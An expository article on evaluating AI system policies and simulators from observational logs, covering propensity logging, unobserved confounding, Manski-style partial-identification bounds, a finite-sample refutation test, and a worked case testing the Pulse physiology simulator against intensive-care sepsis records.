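In one example, one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the new rule chooses the better action 90% of the time, the operator gets the best log by choosing it about 96% of the time. If the new rule chooses the better action only 10% of the time, the operator gets the best log by choosing it 25% of the time. In both cases, the log gives a more precise estimate than running the new rule itself would, and more users get a good outcome while the operator collects the data.

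Choosing every action with equal probability protects best against the worst case when the operator knows neither the new rule nor the success rates, but it can waste a lot of data. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, Douglas and colleagues evaluated a rule that chose among the ten best. Logging 1,000 choices concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as logging 100,000 choices made uniformly at random.

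For a rule that always takes the same action in a given situation, however, the most precise log comes from running that rule. If the support company cares only about the forecast for handing over every chat, it would learn the most per chat by handing over every chat. A mixed log is more useful when the company wants to check several predictions or avoid exposing everyone to an untested rule.

If operators leave out unpromising actions altogether, they can reduce the total error when they have little data, but the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the log grows. Douglas and colleagues give an extreme case in which the log contains only actions that the new rule would never take. The estimate is then always zero, which makes it stable but useless. A log tuned to one rule can likewise be of little use for testing a simulator's other predictions. Their results also cover only single decisions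 that end in success or failure, and they rest on proofs and simulations, not a live trial.

### Probabilities estimated afterwards

Many operators never log the probability of each choice. According to Athey and colleagues, some technology firms don't because calculating the probability of choosing one item from a large catalogue takes a lot of computation. Operators often estimate these probabilities from the log instead.

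Weighting can go wrong with the support company's original log. The assistant handed over 7,000 of 10,000 chats, so an analyst might set p to 0.7 for all of them. The weighted estimate is then (5,600/0.7)/10,000, or 80%, the same as the success rate in the log. If the true rate is 56%, the estimate is 24 points too high.

Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, derive the size of this error:

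bias = average of R × π × (1/p̂ − 1/p)

R is the outcome, π is the new rule's probability of the logged action, p̂ is the estimated propensity and p is the true one. In the 56% world, staff steered every patient customer to a handover, so p was 1 for each chat handed over. The bias is 0.56 × (1/0.7 − 1), or 0.24. The customers who would leave add nothing to the bias, since staff would have solved none of their problems. But the analyst can't calculate this, because the true p depends on notes missing from the log. Without those notes or a further assumption, such as a limit on how strongly hidden causes affect the decision, the log doesn't determine the bias.

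Standard checks on the data do not reveal the problem either. The first check compares how often each action occurs with its stated propensity. It passes automatically, because the analyst computed the propensities from those same frequencies. A second check is whether the weights average 1, as they should. Here 70% of chats have a weight of 1/0.7 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the average is exactly 1. Jeunen and London prove that the weights pass this check for every new rule one might evaluate, no matter how strong the confounding is.

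They also simulated a recommender with two items and two types of user. A niche item pleases every niche user and nobody else, while a general item pleases 70% of both types. The recommender gives each user the item that suits their type, except in a share ε of cases, when it gives the other item. The analyst doesn't see the types. If the two types are equally common, showing everyone the niche item would please 50% of users and showing everyone the general item would please 70%, so the general item is the better choice.

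With ε at 0.1, however, 90% of the people who received the niche item liked it, so its estimated value is 90%. The analyst picks the wrong item whenever ε is below 0.3. If only a quarter of users are niche users, the true value falls to 25%, but at ε = 0.1 the estimate is still 75%, enough to beat the general item. Jeunen and London drew two million samples, so the error isn't due to a small log. It disappears at ε = 0.5, where the recommender chooses each item with equal probability. So a recommender that matches items to users more accurately produces a more misleading log, unless it records its probabilities.

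Analysts of language models also reconstruct propensities. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a health coach with seven student users and 280 rated replies. They trained classifiers to predict when the coach would use a tool, such as web search, and whether its reply would be concise or detailed, then used these predictions as propensities. Always using a tool had the highest estimated value overall, but it appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities.

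The predicted probabilities of tool use differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. The classifiers also worked from a summary of each conversation, so the coach could have reacted to something the summary left out that also affected the rating. The paper describes its findings as preliminary because the study had so few users.

Other analysts fit a model of the outcome instead of using propensities. *Beyond IPS* (2026) improves such models for advertising systems but still recommends live tests for candidates whose choices rarely appear in the log.

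### How hidden causes get back in

In principle, an operator that knows every input to its software should have no unobserved confounding. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo start from this premise in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) and show how ordinary engineering introduces such confounding anyway. AI products have additional sources of confounding.

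Users often choose the model themselves or decide whether to turn on a feature. In those cases the software makes no choice, so there is no probability to record. Asking users for their reasons would capture only some of the hidden causes of their choices. The operator could instead assign the model or feature at random in a small share of conversations. Jin and Syrgkanis study how to combine such an experiment with ordinary logs.

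When a person overrides the software's choice, the recorded probability no longer matches the action taken. Editors at the news site MSN sometimes lock a story in place, and a typical system then logs the editors' story with the probability of the software's choice. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated overrides in 10% of MSN's data, the performance estimated in training differed from that on test data by a factor of 3.0. With correct data, the difference was always within 5%. Logging the software's random choice, the probability of that choice and the final action separately fixes the problem. The support company could then learn what happens when the assistant proposes a handover that staff may overrule. To learn the effect of the handover itself, the company would need a random share of chats in which staff can't intervene.

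A router, which decides which model answers a query, may rely on signals that are not logged, such as the query's difficulty or how busy the servers are. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to correct for this. An operator can avoid the question by recording the router's probability for each model at the moment of the decision, since that probability already reflects every signal the router used. But many routers always pick the option with the highest score, so the recorded probabilities are 1 and 0. Operators of these routers also have to route a small share of queries at random.

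Memory causes similar trouble. An assistant that remembers last week's complaint may hand over the customer sooner, and the same customer may be harder to satisfy, but this week's transcript doesn't show the complaint. A link to the stored memory is not enough, because the memory may change before anyone analyses the log. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this kind of fault by replacing the browsing history in 20% of the training data with default values, which produced a discrepancy of 1.2 times. The operator should save a copy of the full input at each turn. If the operator only wants the average effect of an action the software drew at random, the probability recorded at the time is enough.

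Finally, analysts can create confounding by ignoring something in the log. In an example by Merkov and colleagues, a recommender uses an extra feature of each user for one day. The team then drops the feature and trains the next model on that day's log. Because the feature had influenced which items people saw, the new model's estimates for some items are wrong. In a simulation, the model's click rate fell, then recovered a day later, once the training log came from a system without the feature. In an A/B test where both versions learn from a shared log, the damage to the version without the feature lasted the whole test. Training each version on its own log removed the bias but left less data for each.

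A simulator trained on the combined logs of several versions of an assistant runs the same risk. Its developer can give the simulator every input that any version used, or train and check it on traffic where the assistant chose at random without regard to those inputs.

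## The case for using logs only to refute

An operator has to set up random choices before it collects a log, but developers also hold older logs from systems that didn't randomise, or whose staff stepped in for reasons nobody wrote down. The support company's 10,000 chats are of this kind. For such logs, Cornish and colleagues propose accepting a conclusion about a simulator only if it would hold whatever the hidden causes were and however strongly they acted, a standard that only refutations can meet.

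A test that follows the rule will rarely reject a correct simulator, and the developer can choose how rarely. The tradeoff is that many wrong simulators will pass. Cornish and colleagues describe this choice as preferring "soundness over completeness", arguing that a misleading verdict is worse than none when people will act on it.

This case combines Popper's idea of refutation with a method of calculation from the economist Charles Manski. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends that researchers first work out what the data imply under assumptions that almost everyone accepts, and only then add contested ones. People who disagree about the contested assumptions can still agree on the first conclusions.

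### Filling in the outcomes nobody saw

Manski published his bounds on the average outcome of an action in 1990. They start from the general form of the earlier expression 0.56 + 0.3q. Let P(a) be the share of users who received action a, and let m be their average outcome. Then:

average of Y(a) = P(a) × m + (1 − P(a)) × (average outcome that the other users would have had under a)

The log contains everything here except the last average. If every outcome lies between 0 and 1, that average does too, so an analyst can fill it in with the worst value and then with the best:

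P(a) × m ≤ average of Y(a) ≤ P(a) × m + 1 − P(a)

For handovers, this gives the earlier range of 56% to 86%. The range is 30 percentage points wide because nobody saw the result of a handover for 30% of chats.

For example, three simulators might forecast that staff would solve 92%, 80% and 60% of chats if the assistant handed over every one. The log rules out the first forecast because staff failed in 1,400 of the logged handovers. Even if they would have solved all 3,000 kept chats, the total would be 8,600, not 9,200. The log can't rule out the 80% or 60% forecast, since staff would need to solve only 2,400 or 400 of the kept chats, respectively, to match them.

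The same reasoning works for any outcome with known limits, so each recorded fact about a chat offers another chance to refute the simulator. It also works for whole distributions, but checking each bound separately can miss a contradiction. Suppose 2,000 of the 7,000 logged handovers ended within five minutes, 3,000 took between five and ten minutes, and 2,000 took longer. If the assistant handed over every chat, between 20% and 50% would end within five minutes, and between 50% and 80% within ten. A simulator that forecasts 45% within five minutes and 55% within ten satisfies both bounds. But its forecasts imply that only 10% of chats would take between five and ten minutes, and the logged handovers in that range already make up 30% of all chats.

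Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives an example with the same structure. To be compatible with the log, a simulator must assign every range of outcomes a probability at least as large as the share of all users who received the action and had an outcome in that range. Checking only the thresholds can miss a contradiction.

When an outcome has no upper limit, such as the cost of fixing a mistake, the log places no upper limit on its average, because a few unseen disasters could make the average arbitrarily high. The median is still bounded if enough outcomes are observed. With 70% observed, the median over all chats must lie between about the 29th and 71st percentiles of the observed outcomes, however extreme the rest may be.

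### Whether handing over helps at all

The company may also want to compare handing over every chat with keeping every chat. The assistant solved 1,500 of the 3,000 chats it kept, and nobody knows how it would have done with the other 7,000.

| Share of chats solved | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over every chat | 56% | 86% |
| Keep every chat | 15% | 85% |
| Gain from handing over instead of keeping, in points | −29 | +71 |

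The gain is lowest when we assume the worst case for handovers and the best case for keeping, and highest when we assume the reverse. Both combinations are possible because the unseen outcomes belong to different chats.

With two actions and outcomes between 0 and 1, this last range is always 1 wide. The log records only one of each chat's two potential outcomes, so the widths of the two separate bounds, 1 − P(handover) and 1 − P(keep), add up to 1. Without the log, the gain could be anything from −1 to 1, so the log halves the range.

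The remaining half of the range always contains zero, because any such log is compatible with every chat ending the same way under either action. For the support company, that would mean 71% of chats solved under both policies. The log alone therefore cannot show whether handing over helps or harms, no matter how many chats it contains. Molinari shows that with more than two actions, the range for any pair is at least as wide, because some users received neither action.

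A comparison with the current rule has the same problem. Under that rule, 71% of chats are solved. Handing over every chat would affect only the 3,000 that the assistant now keeps, where the number solved could fall from 1,500 to zero or rise to 3,000. The switch could therefore lower or raise the share of chats solved by up to 15 percentage points.

Many researchers have found such ranges too wide to be worth reporting. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis for surveys with missing answers, but he later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the bounds on an effect as often uninteresting in practice because they often include zero. This is a serious problem for estimating an effect, but it matters less for catching a bad simulator, because any forecast outside the range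 is refuted. A forecast that handing over will bring a gain of 75 points is wrong in every scenario compatible with the log. But a forecast of a 10-point gain will pass even if the truth is a 10-point loss.

### What a further assumption would buy

A developer can narrow the bounds by making stronger assumptions, but this makes the conclusion less credible. Manski (2025) calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*.

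The company might assume, for instance, that staff can solve any problem that the assistant can. Staff would then have solved at least the 1,500 kept chats that the assistant solved, which would raise the lower bound from 56% to 71% and refute the forecast of 60%. The assumption also determines the sign of the effect, but only because it implies that handovers never make outcomes worse. In the world where customers with impatient habits leave during a handover, the assumption is false, and the company would reject a simulator that correctly forecast 56%.

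Another assumption is that different groups of people would respond alike. In an example from Manski, data from each of three clinicians give a range for the survival rate under a treatment: 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% respectively. If the three groups of patients would respond alike, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%.

Some assumptions of this kind are themselves testable. If the three ranges had not overlapped, the data would have shown that the patients do not all respond alike. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) applies similar logic to simulators of medical treatment that combine data with an assumed mechanism. The analyst rejects the mechanism if no simulator close to it is compatible with the data. A developer can also assume a limit on how strongly hidden causes affect the system's choices.

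This is consistent with the position of Cornish and colleagues, who accept that extra assumptions can be worthwhile when people have reason to believe them. A developer who works out the no-assumption bounds first can tell which refutations depend on the extra assumption.

### Plans with several steps

Manski's bounds treat a whole sequence of actions as one action, and few users in a log will have received any particular long sequence. The bounds also apply only to groups defined by what the log recorded before the first action. A developer often wants to test the simulator's predictions for a more specific group, such as customers who react badly to the assistant's first message. Cornish and colleagues' main technical contribution is a set of bounds for such groups.

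Suppose a company has a new log of 10,000 chats and a plan in which the assistant sends a troubleshooting guide (a1), then hands the chat to staff (a2). The company wants a forecast for the customers who would reply that the guide had failed (reply state B).

| What happened | Chats | What the log shows about the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant didn't send the guide | 1,000 | Neither the customer's reply to the guide nor the final result |
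| It sent the guide and the customer gave some other reply | 6,000 | These customers are outside the group |
| The customer reported failure and the assistant kept the chat | 300 | The customer is in the group, but the result of a handover is missing |
| The customer reported failure and the assistant handed over | 2,700 | Staff solved 2,160 |

Nobody knows how the 1,000 customers in the first row would have replied to the guide, so nobody knows which of them belong to the group. Manski's formula requires the group's size, which the log does not determine.

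Cornish and colleagues deal with this by recording how long each chat followed the plan. For a plan a1, …, at, let N be the last step up to which every logged action matches the planned one. N is 0 if the first action differed, and t if the chat followed the whole plan. The analyst keeps a chat if it fits the description of the group at every step up to N, and ignores whatever happened after the chat left the plan. This keeps 4,000 chats, of which 1,000 have N = 0, 300 have N = 1, and 2,700 have N = 2. The other 6,000 drop out because those customers received the guide and did not report failure.

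Now let Ylo be the recorded outcome if the chat followed the whole plan, and the lowest possible outcome if it did not. Define Yup in the same way with the highest possible outcome. The theorem is:

average of Ylo over the chats kept ≤ average of Y(a1, …, at) over the group ≤ average of Yup over the chats kept

In the example, the lower bound is 2,160/4,000 = 0.54. The upper bound adds the 1,300 chats with missing results, giving 3,460/4,000 = 0.865.

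This works because the 4,000 include everyone in the group. The calculation drops a chat only when the log shows that the customer, treated according to the plan up to that point, did not fit the description. The group's true size is therefore between 3,000, if none of the 1,000 would have reported failure, and 4,000, if all of them would have. The 2,700 chats that followed the whole plan belong to it either way. Manski's lower bound for the group would be 2,160 divided by its true size. The company doesn't know that size, but dividing by 4,000, the largest it could be, gives a lower bound that cannot be too high. Any chats among the 4,000 that don't belong to the group count as failures in the lower bound, which can only lower it, and as successes in the upper bound, which can only raise it.

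If an analyst left out the 1,000 chats and used only the 3,000 in which a customer reported failure, the bounds would be 72% and 82%, which are too narrow. Staff may have seen in the notes that these 1,000 customers had a fault that neither the guide nor a person could fix, and told the assistant to skip the guide. If staff would have solved 240 of the 300 chats and none of the 1,000, the true rate is 60%, and the company would wrongly conclude that the logs refute a forecast of 60%.

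The general formula for the width, when outcomes lie between 0 and 1, is

width = 1 − (share of the chats kept that followed the whole plan)

Here that is 1 − 2,700/4,000, or 0.325. The company could instead ask what would happen if the assistant followed both steps with all 10,000 customers, whatever they replied to the guide. The assistant also handed over 600 of the 6,000 chats in the second row, so 3,300 of the 10,000 chats followed this plan, and Manski's bounds have a width of 1 − 3,300/10,000, or 0.67.

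One interval is about customers for whom the guide would fail, and the other is about all customers, including those whose problem the guide would solve. Knowing more about the first group doesn't narrow the range for all customers, but it adds a test where the log has good coverage. That test shows that a simulator forecasting 50% for the customers who report failure is wrong, even if its overall average falls within the wider bounds.

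The company can also test how the simulator models the first step. Between 3,000 and 4,000 of the 10,000 customers would report that the guide had failed, so a simulator in which only 10% do so is wrong, regardless of what it predicts about handovers.

### Why no analysis can narrow these bounds

Cornish and colleagues prove that no method can derive tighter bounds from the same log without further assumptions, because there is always a possible world that produces exactly the same log and in which the true value lies exactly on the bound. Econometricians call such bounds sharp.

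In the example, if all 1,000 customers who never received the guide would have reported that it failed, the group would have 4,000 members. If staff would have solved none of those customers' problems, and none of the 300 that the assistant kept, they would solve 2,160 of the group's problems, a true rate of 54%. If staff would instead have solved all 1,300, the true rate would be 86.5%. The log is the same in both cases, so any method that reported a range narrower than 54% to 86.5% would be wrong in at least one of them, even if it used what the assistant did later in each chat.

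Choosing ever more specific groups eventually increases the width. The 1,000 customers who left the plan at the first step could have given any reply to the guide, so they stay in the calculation for every group the company defines by a reply. If only 300 customers gave a rarer reply, and the assistant then handed over 270 of their chats, the calculation would keep 1,300 chats and the width would rise to 1 − 270/1,300, or 0.79.

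Bounds that depend on the exact value of a continuous quantity, such as the customer's response time, cannot be narrower than 0 to 1, which makes them useless. The chance that a logged customer took any exact time, such as 41.3072 seconds with endless further digits, is zero, but all 1,000 of the unobserved customers might have taken exactly that long. The log would then contain no relevant outcomes for that time, and the missing ones could all be 0 or all be 1. The same could be true of any other exact time. Cornish and colleagues prove this limit on the bounds for logs with nothing recorded before the first action, and conjecture that it holds more generally.

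So the developer has to test ranges, such as "replied within a minute". But exact values recorded before the first action don't necessarily make the bounds trivial, because the log contains them for every user, including those who then left the plan. The developer still needs enough similar users to estimate the bounds.

### The test itself

The bounds are estimated from a finite log, and the simulator's average is estimated from runs that involve chance, so both are uncertain. The test by Cornish and colleagues accounts for this uncertainty without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

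The developer first uses a small part of the log to choose the plan, the group, the outcome and the outcome's limits, and keeps the rest for the test. If the developer searched the whole log for the comparison that looked worst for the simulator and then tested it on the same chats, some of the failures would be flukes. Next, the developer starts each simulator run from the opening of a logged chat and imposes the planned actions. The developer uses each opening at most once per plan so that the runs are independent.

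To test whether the forecast of 92% is too high, the company writes down the recorded result for each logged chat that the assistant handed over, and a 1 for each chat that it kept. The average of these numbers estimates the upper bound, 0.86. The average over the simulator's runs estimates its forecast, 0.92. The test then puts a margin of error around each average, using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value. If the developer accepts a probability α of wrongly rejecting a correct forecast, the margin is:

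Δ = √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

For outcomes with other limits, the margin is multiplied by the distance between them. The company rejects the forecast if the simulator's average minus its margin is still above the log's average plus its margin. With α at 0.05, the results depend on the amount of data:

| Logged chats, and simulator runs | Margin | Upper bound is at most | Simulator's rate is at least | Reject 92%? |
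|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of each | 0.043 | 0.903 | 0.877 | No |
| 10,000 of each | 0.014 | 0.874 | 0.906 | Yes |

A correct forecast can fail this test only if at least one of the two margins is too small. Each margin has a probability of at most α/2 of being too small, so a correct forecast fails with probability at most α, whatever the sample size. A test for a forecast that is too low works the same way, with zeros for the kept chats.

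The guarantee makes the test cautious, so rejecting the 92% figure takes about 2,050 logged chats and as many simulator runs. Cornish and colleagues also describe a bootstrap method, which estimates the margins by repeatedly resampling the data. Its margins are usually smaller, but its guarantee is only approximate. Under an ordinary normal approximation, 1,000 of each would be enough here, with limits of about 0.88 and 0.90.

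For a group such as the customers who report that the guide failed, n is the number of logged chats that stay in the calculation or, for the simulator, the number of runs that reach the same state. If no logged chat in the group followed the whole plan, or no simulated run entered the group, the test never rejects.

A developer will usually test many forecasts at once, and at a level of 0.05 about one in twenty correct forecasts could fail by chance. Cornish and colleagues use Holm's correction. With 100 tests, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/100, the next no more than 0.05/99, and so on, and the rejections stop at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the probability of even one false rejection at or below 0.05, whether or not the tests are related. The correction makes wrong forecasts harder to reject, but only modestly when data are plentiful. With 10,000 chats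 and runs, the strictest of the 100 thresholds raises the margin from 0.014 to 0.020, and the forecast of 92% still fails.

### What a rejection takes for granted

The test assumes nothing about confounders, but it does assume that the chats are independent draws from one population. If a single outage caused hundreds of them, the log contains less information than the same number of independent chats would, so the margins are too small.

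The test also requires, as weighting does, that the treatment of one customer not affect the others. If a longer queue drove away some of the 5,600 customers whom staff helped, the floor of 56% would no longer hold for the new policy, and a forecast of 50% could be right even though it fails the test. The ceiling would probably still hold, and with it the rejection of 92%, because a longer queue is unlikely to make the 1,400 failed handovers succeed.

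The developer needs to know the highest and lowest possible outcomes. These are obvious when the outcome is "solved or not solved". For a quantity such as waiting time, the developer can choose limits and clip the data in both the log and the simulator, for example by counting every wait of more than 30 minutes as 30 minutes. The test is then valid, but only for the average of the clipped values.

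Actions and outcomes must mean the same thing in the simulator and the logs. If a handover connects the customer immediately in the simulator but involved a ten-minute wait in the logs, the two are different actions with the same name. Likewise, staff may mark a chat as solved when they close it, while the simulator counts a problem as solved only if the customer doesn't return.

Finally, the process must not have changed between the log and the forecast period. If the company has since doubled its staff, the old log could refute a simulator that describes the present correctly.

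So if a test fails, either the simulator or one of these assumptions is wrong. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, and Manski remarks that econometricians find it so obvious they rarely discuss it. The remaining assumptions are easier to check than the absence of confounding. The company can read the code to see what a handover does, compare early months with late ones, and count repeat customers. If these checks find no problem, the developer learns from the rejection which plan and which kind of user the simulator gets wrong, and whether its forecast is too high or too low. That is enough for the developer to stop relying on those forecasts or start looking for the fault.

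### What it means when a simulator passes

A simulator can pass because its forecast is right, because its forecast is wrong but within the bounds, or because the log is too small. The forecast of 92% passes with 1,000 chats only because the log is too small, and more data would refute it. The forecasts of 80% and 60% would pass even with a billion chats, and so would the first simulator if its developer adjusted it to forecast 85%. A developer who wants to know which case applies should report the bounds and margins along with the verdict.

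A simulator that exactly reproduces, step by step, what followed each action in the log can fail a test against that log only by chance. Every log is compatible with a world without confounding, in which users who didn't receive an action would have fared like similar users who did. The simulator is correct in that world, so the log cannot refute it. Molinari makes the corresponding point about missing data, where the assumption that unseen outcomes resemble the seen ones is "non-refutable".

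This is a weakness for developers of AI systems, who often train their simulators on the same logs they would use for the test. The 80% forecast, for example, just repeats the success rate of past handovers. The test is more likely to refute a simulator built from other knowledge, such as the model of human physiology that Cornish and colleagues tested on intensive-care records. It can also refute a learned simulator that fits the log badly for some group of users.

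Meanwhile, the company has to choose a policy with two forecasts still unrefuted. The current rule solves 71% of chats, so a manager who believes the 80% forecast would switch to handing over every chat, and one who believes the 60% forecast would not. Manski argues that a decision-maker in this position need not pick one of the surviving theories. The company could instead calculate each policy's maximum regret, the most by which it could fall short of the best available policy in any world compatible with the data.

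Handing over every chat could be as much as 29 points worse than keeping every chat, while keeping them all could be as much as 71 points worse than handing them over. The current rule could be at most 15 points worse than the better of these, since neither can solve more than 86%. If those are the only three options, the company would minimise its maximum regret by leaving the rule alone until it has better evidence.

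## A worked refutation: a physiology simulator and intensive-care records

Cornish and colleagues applied their test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source program that simulates the human body as a network of connected compartments. Instructors use it to train medical staff, and researchers use it to try out ventilator settings. Its equations come from physiology, so its predictions could easily conflict with the records, unlike those of a simulator trained on a log. Its developers had checked it against published values and medical experts' opinions.

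The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Cornish and colleagues selected 11,677 adults with sepsis, which they defined as a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The study used 17 recorded facts about each patient, such as age, heart rate and blood chemistry. A doctor at the bedside sees much more, so hidden causes very probably influenced the doses.

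### From hospital records to hypotheses

The study followed each patient for four hours, in one-hour steps. It divided fluid doses into five levels, one for no fluid and four for increasing amounts, and did the same for vasopressors. That makes 25 possible actions an hour and 390,625 possible four-hour plans.

The researchers set aside 583 patients at random and used their records to decide what to test. They looked for treatment plans that doctors had followed, and for groups defined by sex, age and whether the quantity of interest was above or below its median at each hour. This produced 721 forecasts. One might be the average chloride level of the oldest women whose chloride stayed above the median while they received neither drug for two hours. Each forecast gave two hypotheses, that it was not too low and that it was not too high, for a total of 1,442.

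To obtain Pulse's forecasts, the researchers started each of 26,115 runs from a real patient's opening data, gave the planned doses and recorded the results. They then compared these results with the records of the other 11,094 patients. Holm's correction kept the chance of even one false rejection at or below 5% by making each test much stricter. With 1,000 patients and 1,000 runs, the margin of error is 4.3% of the outcome's range for a single test, but 7.4% at the strictest corrected threshold.

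The tests covered only a small part of what Pulse can simulate. For each quantity, they used at most 23 different plans, some shorter than four hours. Doctors gave no vasopressor in 86% of the recorded hours and neither drug in 36%, so most of the possible plans were rare or absent. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether to trust Pulse's results in a search for unusual new treatments.

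### What failed

The test rejected 85 hypotheses. Each rejection concerns a different forecast, since a forecast can't be both too low and too high, so the test rejected 85 of the 721 forecasts, or 12%.

| Quantity | Forecasts tested | Rejected | Rejected with bootstrap margins | Rejected with Manski's bounds (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 47 | 24 | 47 | 1 |
| Sodium | 47 | 21 | 46 | 9 |
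| Potassium | 47 | 13 | 33 | 0 |
| Skin temperature | 43 | 10 | 43 | 9 |
| Calcium | 44 | 5 | 44 | 0 |
| Glucose | 48 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Arterial carbon dioxide pressure | 35 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Bicarbonate | 45 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 77 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Arterial oxygen pressure | 39 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Respiration rate | 86 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Mean blood pressure | 46 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Heart rate | 81 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
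| Diastolic blood pressure | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arterial pH | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text mentions ten quantities with rejections, but its tables show nine. The tables also include 40 forecasts of arterial pH that are not counted in the total of 721. The tables are safer to rely on because they give a count for each quantity.

Pulse's errors for each quantity all went in the same direction. Its forecasts of chloride and skin temperature were too low, and its forecasts of sodium and glucose were too high. A developer can act on the direction of each error more easily than on a single score for overall accuracy.

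The researchers also tested the same plans with Manski's bounds, pooling all patients instead of dividing them into groups. This rejected 22 of 690 hypotheses (3%), compared with 6% for the newer bounds. The difference was largest for chloride. But dividing patients into groups leaves less data for each test. Manski's bounds rejected a larger share of the skin temperature forecasts, and they rejected one forecast of arterial oxygen pressure, where the newer bounds rejected none, so a developer could reasonably run both.

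With bootstrap margins, the number of rejections rose from 85 to 281, including every forecast of chloride, calcium and skin temperature. The extra rejections deserve less confidence because the researchers computed each margin from 100 resamples. The strictest corrected threshold depends on an event with a probability of about 1 in 58,000, which 100 resamples can't measure. The 281 rejections are still a useful guide to where Pulse goes wrong.

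Some forecasts failed even though only about 30% of the patients in the calculation had followed the plan, which leaves bounds covering 70% of the outcome's range. The simulator has to be badly wrong to fail against bounds that wide. Suppose the limits for chloride are 100 and 110 millimoles per litre, and the patients who followed the plan average 105. The lower bound is then 0.3 × 105 + 0.7 × 100 = 101.5. To fail by being too low, Pulse's average would have to be below 101.5 by more than the two margins of error, so most of its simulated patients would have to be near or below the lower limit of 100.

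### When the closer match was the wrong one

Cornish and colleagues also compared Pulse's bicarbonate forecasts with the records in the usual way, by looking at patients who had received the simulated treatment. They did this for two combinations of plan and group. In one, the forecasts were fairly far from the patients' averages, but the test didn't refute them at any of the four hours. In the other, the forecasts were closer to the averages, but the one for the first hour was above the highest value consistent with the records.

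Here is an example of how this can happen, with invented numbers. Suppose bicarbonate is limited to between 20 and 28 millimoles per litre and there is no sampling error.

| | Closer forecast | More distant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who followed the plan | 90% | 40% |
| Their average bicarbonate | 24 | 24 |
| Simulator's forecast for the whole group | 25 | 26 |
| Highest average the records allow | 24.4 | 26.4 |

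The forecast of 25 could be right only if the 10% of patients who received some other treatment would have averaged 34 under the plan, which is above the limit. The forecast of 26 could be right if the other 60% would have averaged 27.3, which is possible. The forecast of 26 is the more distant one and may still be wrong, but these records can't refute it.

The results for glucose were similar. For two combinations of plan and group, the researchers plotted the recorded values against those from Pulse. The two charts look almost the same, but the test rejected one forecast and not the other. The researchers found several more such pairs. The charts leave out patients who departed from the plan, but the test result depends partly on how many patients did so.

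A simulator that matched the records exactly could fail the test only by chance, so a conventional comparison with enough data would detect the same gaps between the two. The test adds a way to tell which gaps hidden causes could explain, which is hard to judge from a gap's size.

### Wrong equations or a wrong set-up

A rejection counts against Pulse as the researchers set it up. Some features of the set-up could have caused a rejection even if Pulse's equations were right.

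The simulated patients' starting values matter most. Version 4 of Pulse let users set seven of the 17 features: age, sex, weight, heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and respiration rate. The other ten started at default values, so a patient who arrived with unusually high chloride began the simulation with the same chloride level as everyone else. Of the 85 rejections, 83 were among the 441 forecasts for quantities that started at a default, and 2 were among the 280 forecasts for quantities that started from the patient's own record.

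The distinction hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to rely on this version of Pulse, because the forecasts are wrong either way, but it matters to an engineer who has to find the fault. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes the rejections as errors in how Pulse responds to interventions. The study doesn't establish that, since a wrong starting value could produce the same rejections even if the simulated body responded to fluids perfectly. The errors also always went in one direction, whatever the plan, which fits a wrong starting value. A developer could check this by testing the change in chloride between the first hour and the fourth, since the test allows any outcome that can be calculated from the record.

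The two rejections for systolic pressure avoid this problem but may have a related one. Nanini and colleagues report that Pulse version 4.3.1 only accepts starting values from 90 to 120 for systolic pressure, 50 to 110 for heart rate and 8 to 20 for respiration rate. Patients with sepsis are often outside these ranges. If the version in the case study had the same limits, Pulse must have rejected some patients' starting values or run on altered ones.

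The starting values may also make the simulator look more accurate than it is on the quantities that passed. Pulse began with each patient's own heart rate and ran for at most four hours, so even a poor model of heart rate had little time to drift from the patient's actual heart rate.

The simulated treatment was also simpler than the real one. Pulse's patients received fluids and vasopressors, and at the third hour they ate, drank and urinated. Real patients may have received insulin and no meal, which could explain some of the excess glucose. The dose records show how much fluid a patient received but not which kind, which could affect the chloride comparison because saline contains more chloride than blood does. Nurses may also have taken some of the recorded temperatures by mouth, and because skin is cooler than the inside of the body, a correct forecast for skin would then look too low.

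Doses were also approximated. Pulse always used the median dose for each level, but the highest level of fluid includes everything above 214 millilitres an hour. If some patients received several times the median, the average outcome at that level could differ from the outcome at the median dose, and a correct simulator could fail the test. This can't explain failures under a plan with neither drug, because the dose is zero in both the records and the simulation. Counting those failures separately would show how much the approximation matters.

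The choice of patients could matter as well, because the study excluded anyone with missing vital signs in the first four hours and anyone whose doctors withdrew treatment. Both can depend on how the patient responded to treatment. A simulator that is right about sepsis patients as a whole could therefore be wrong about those who remained in the data.

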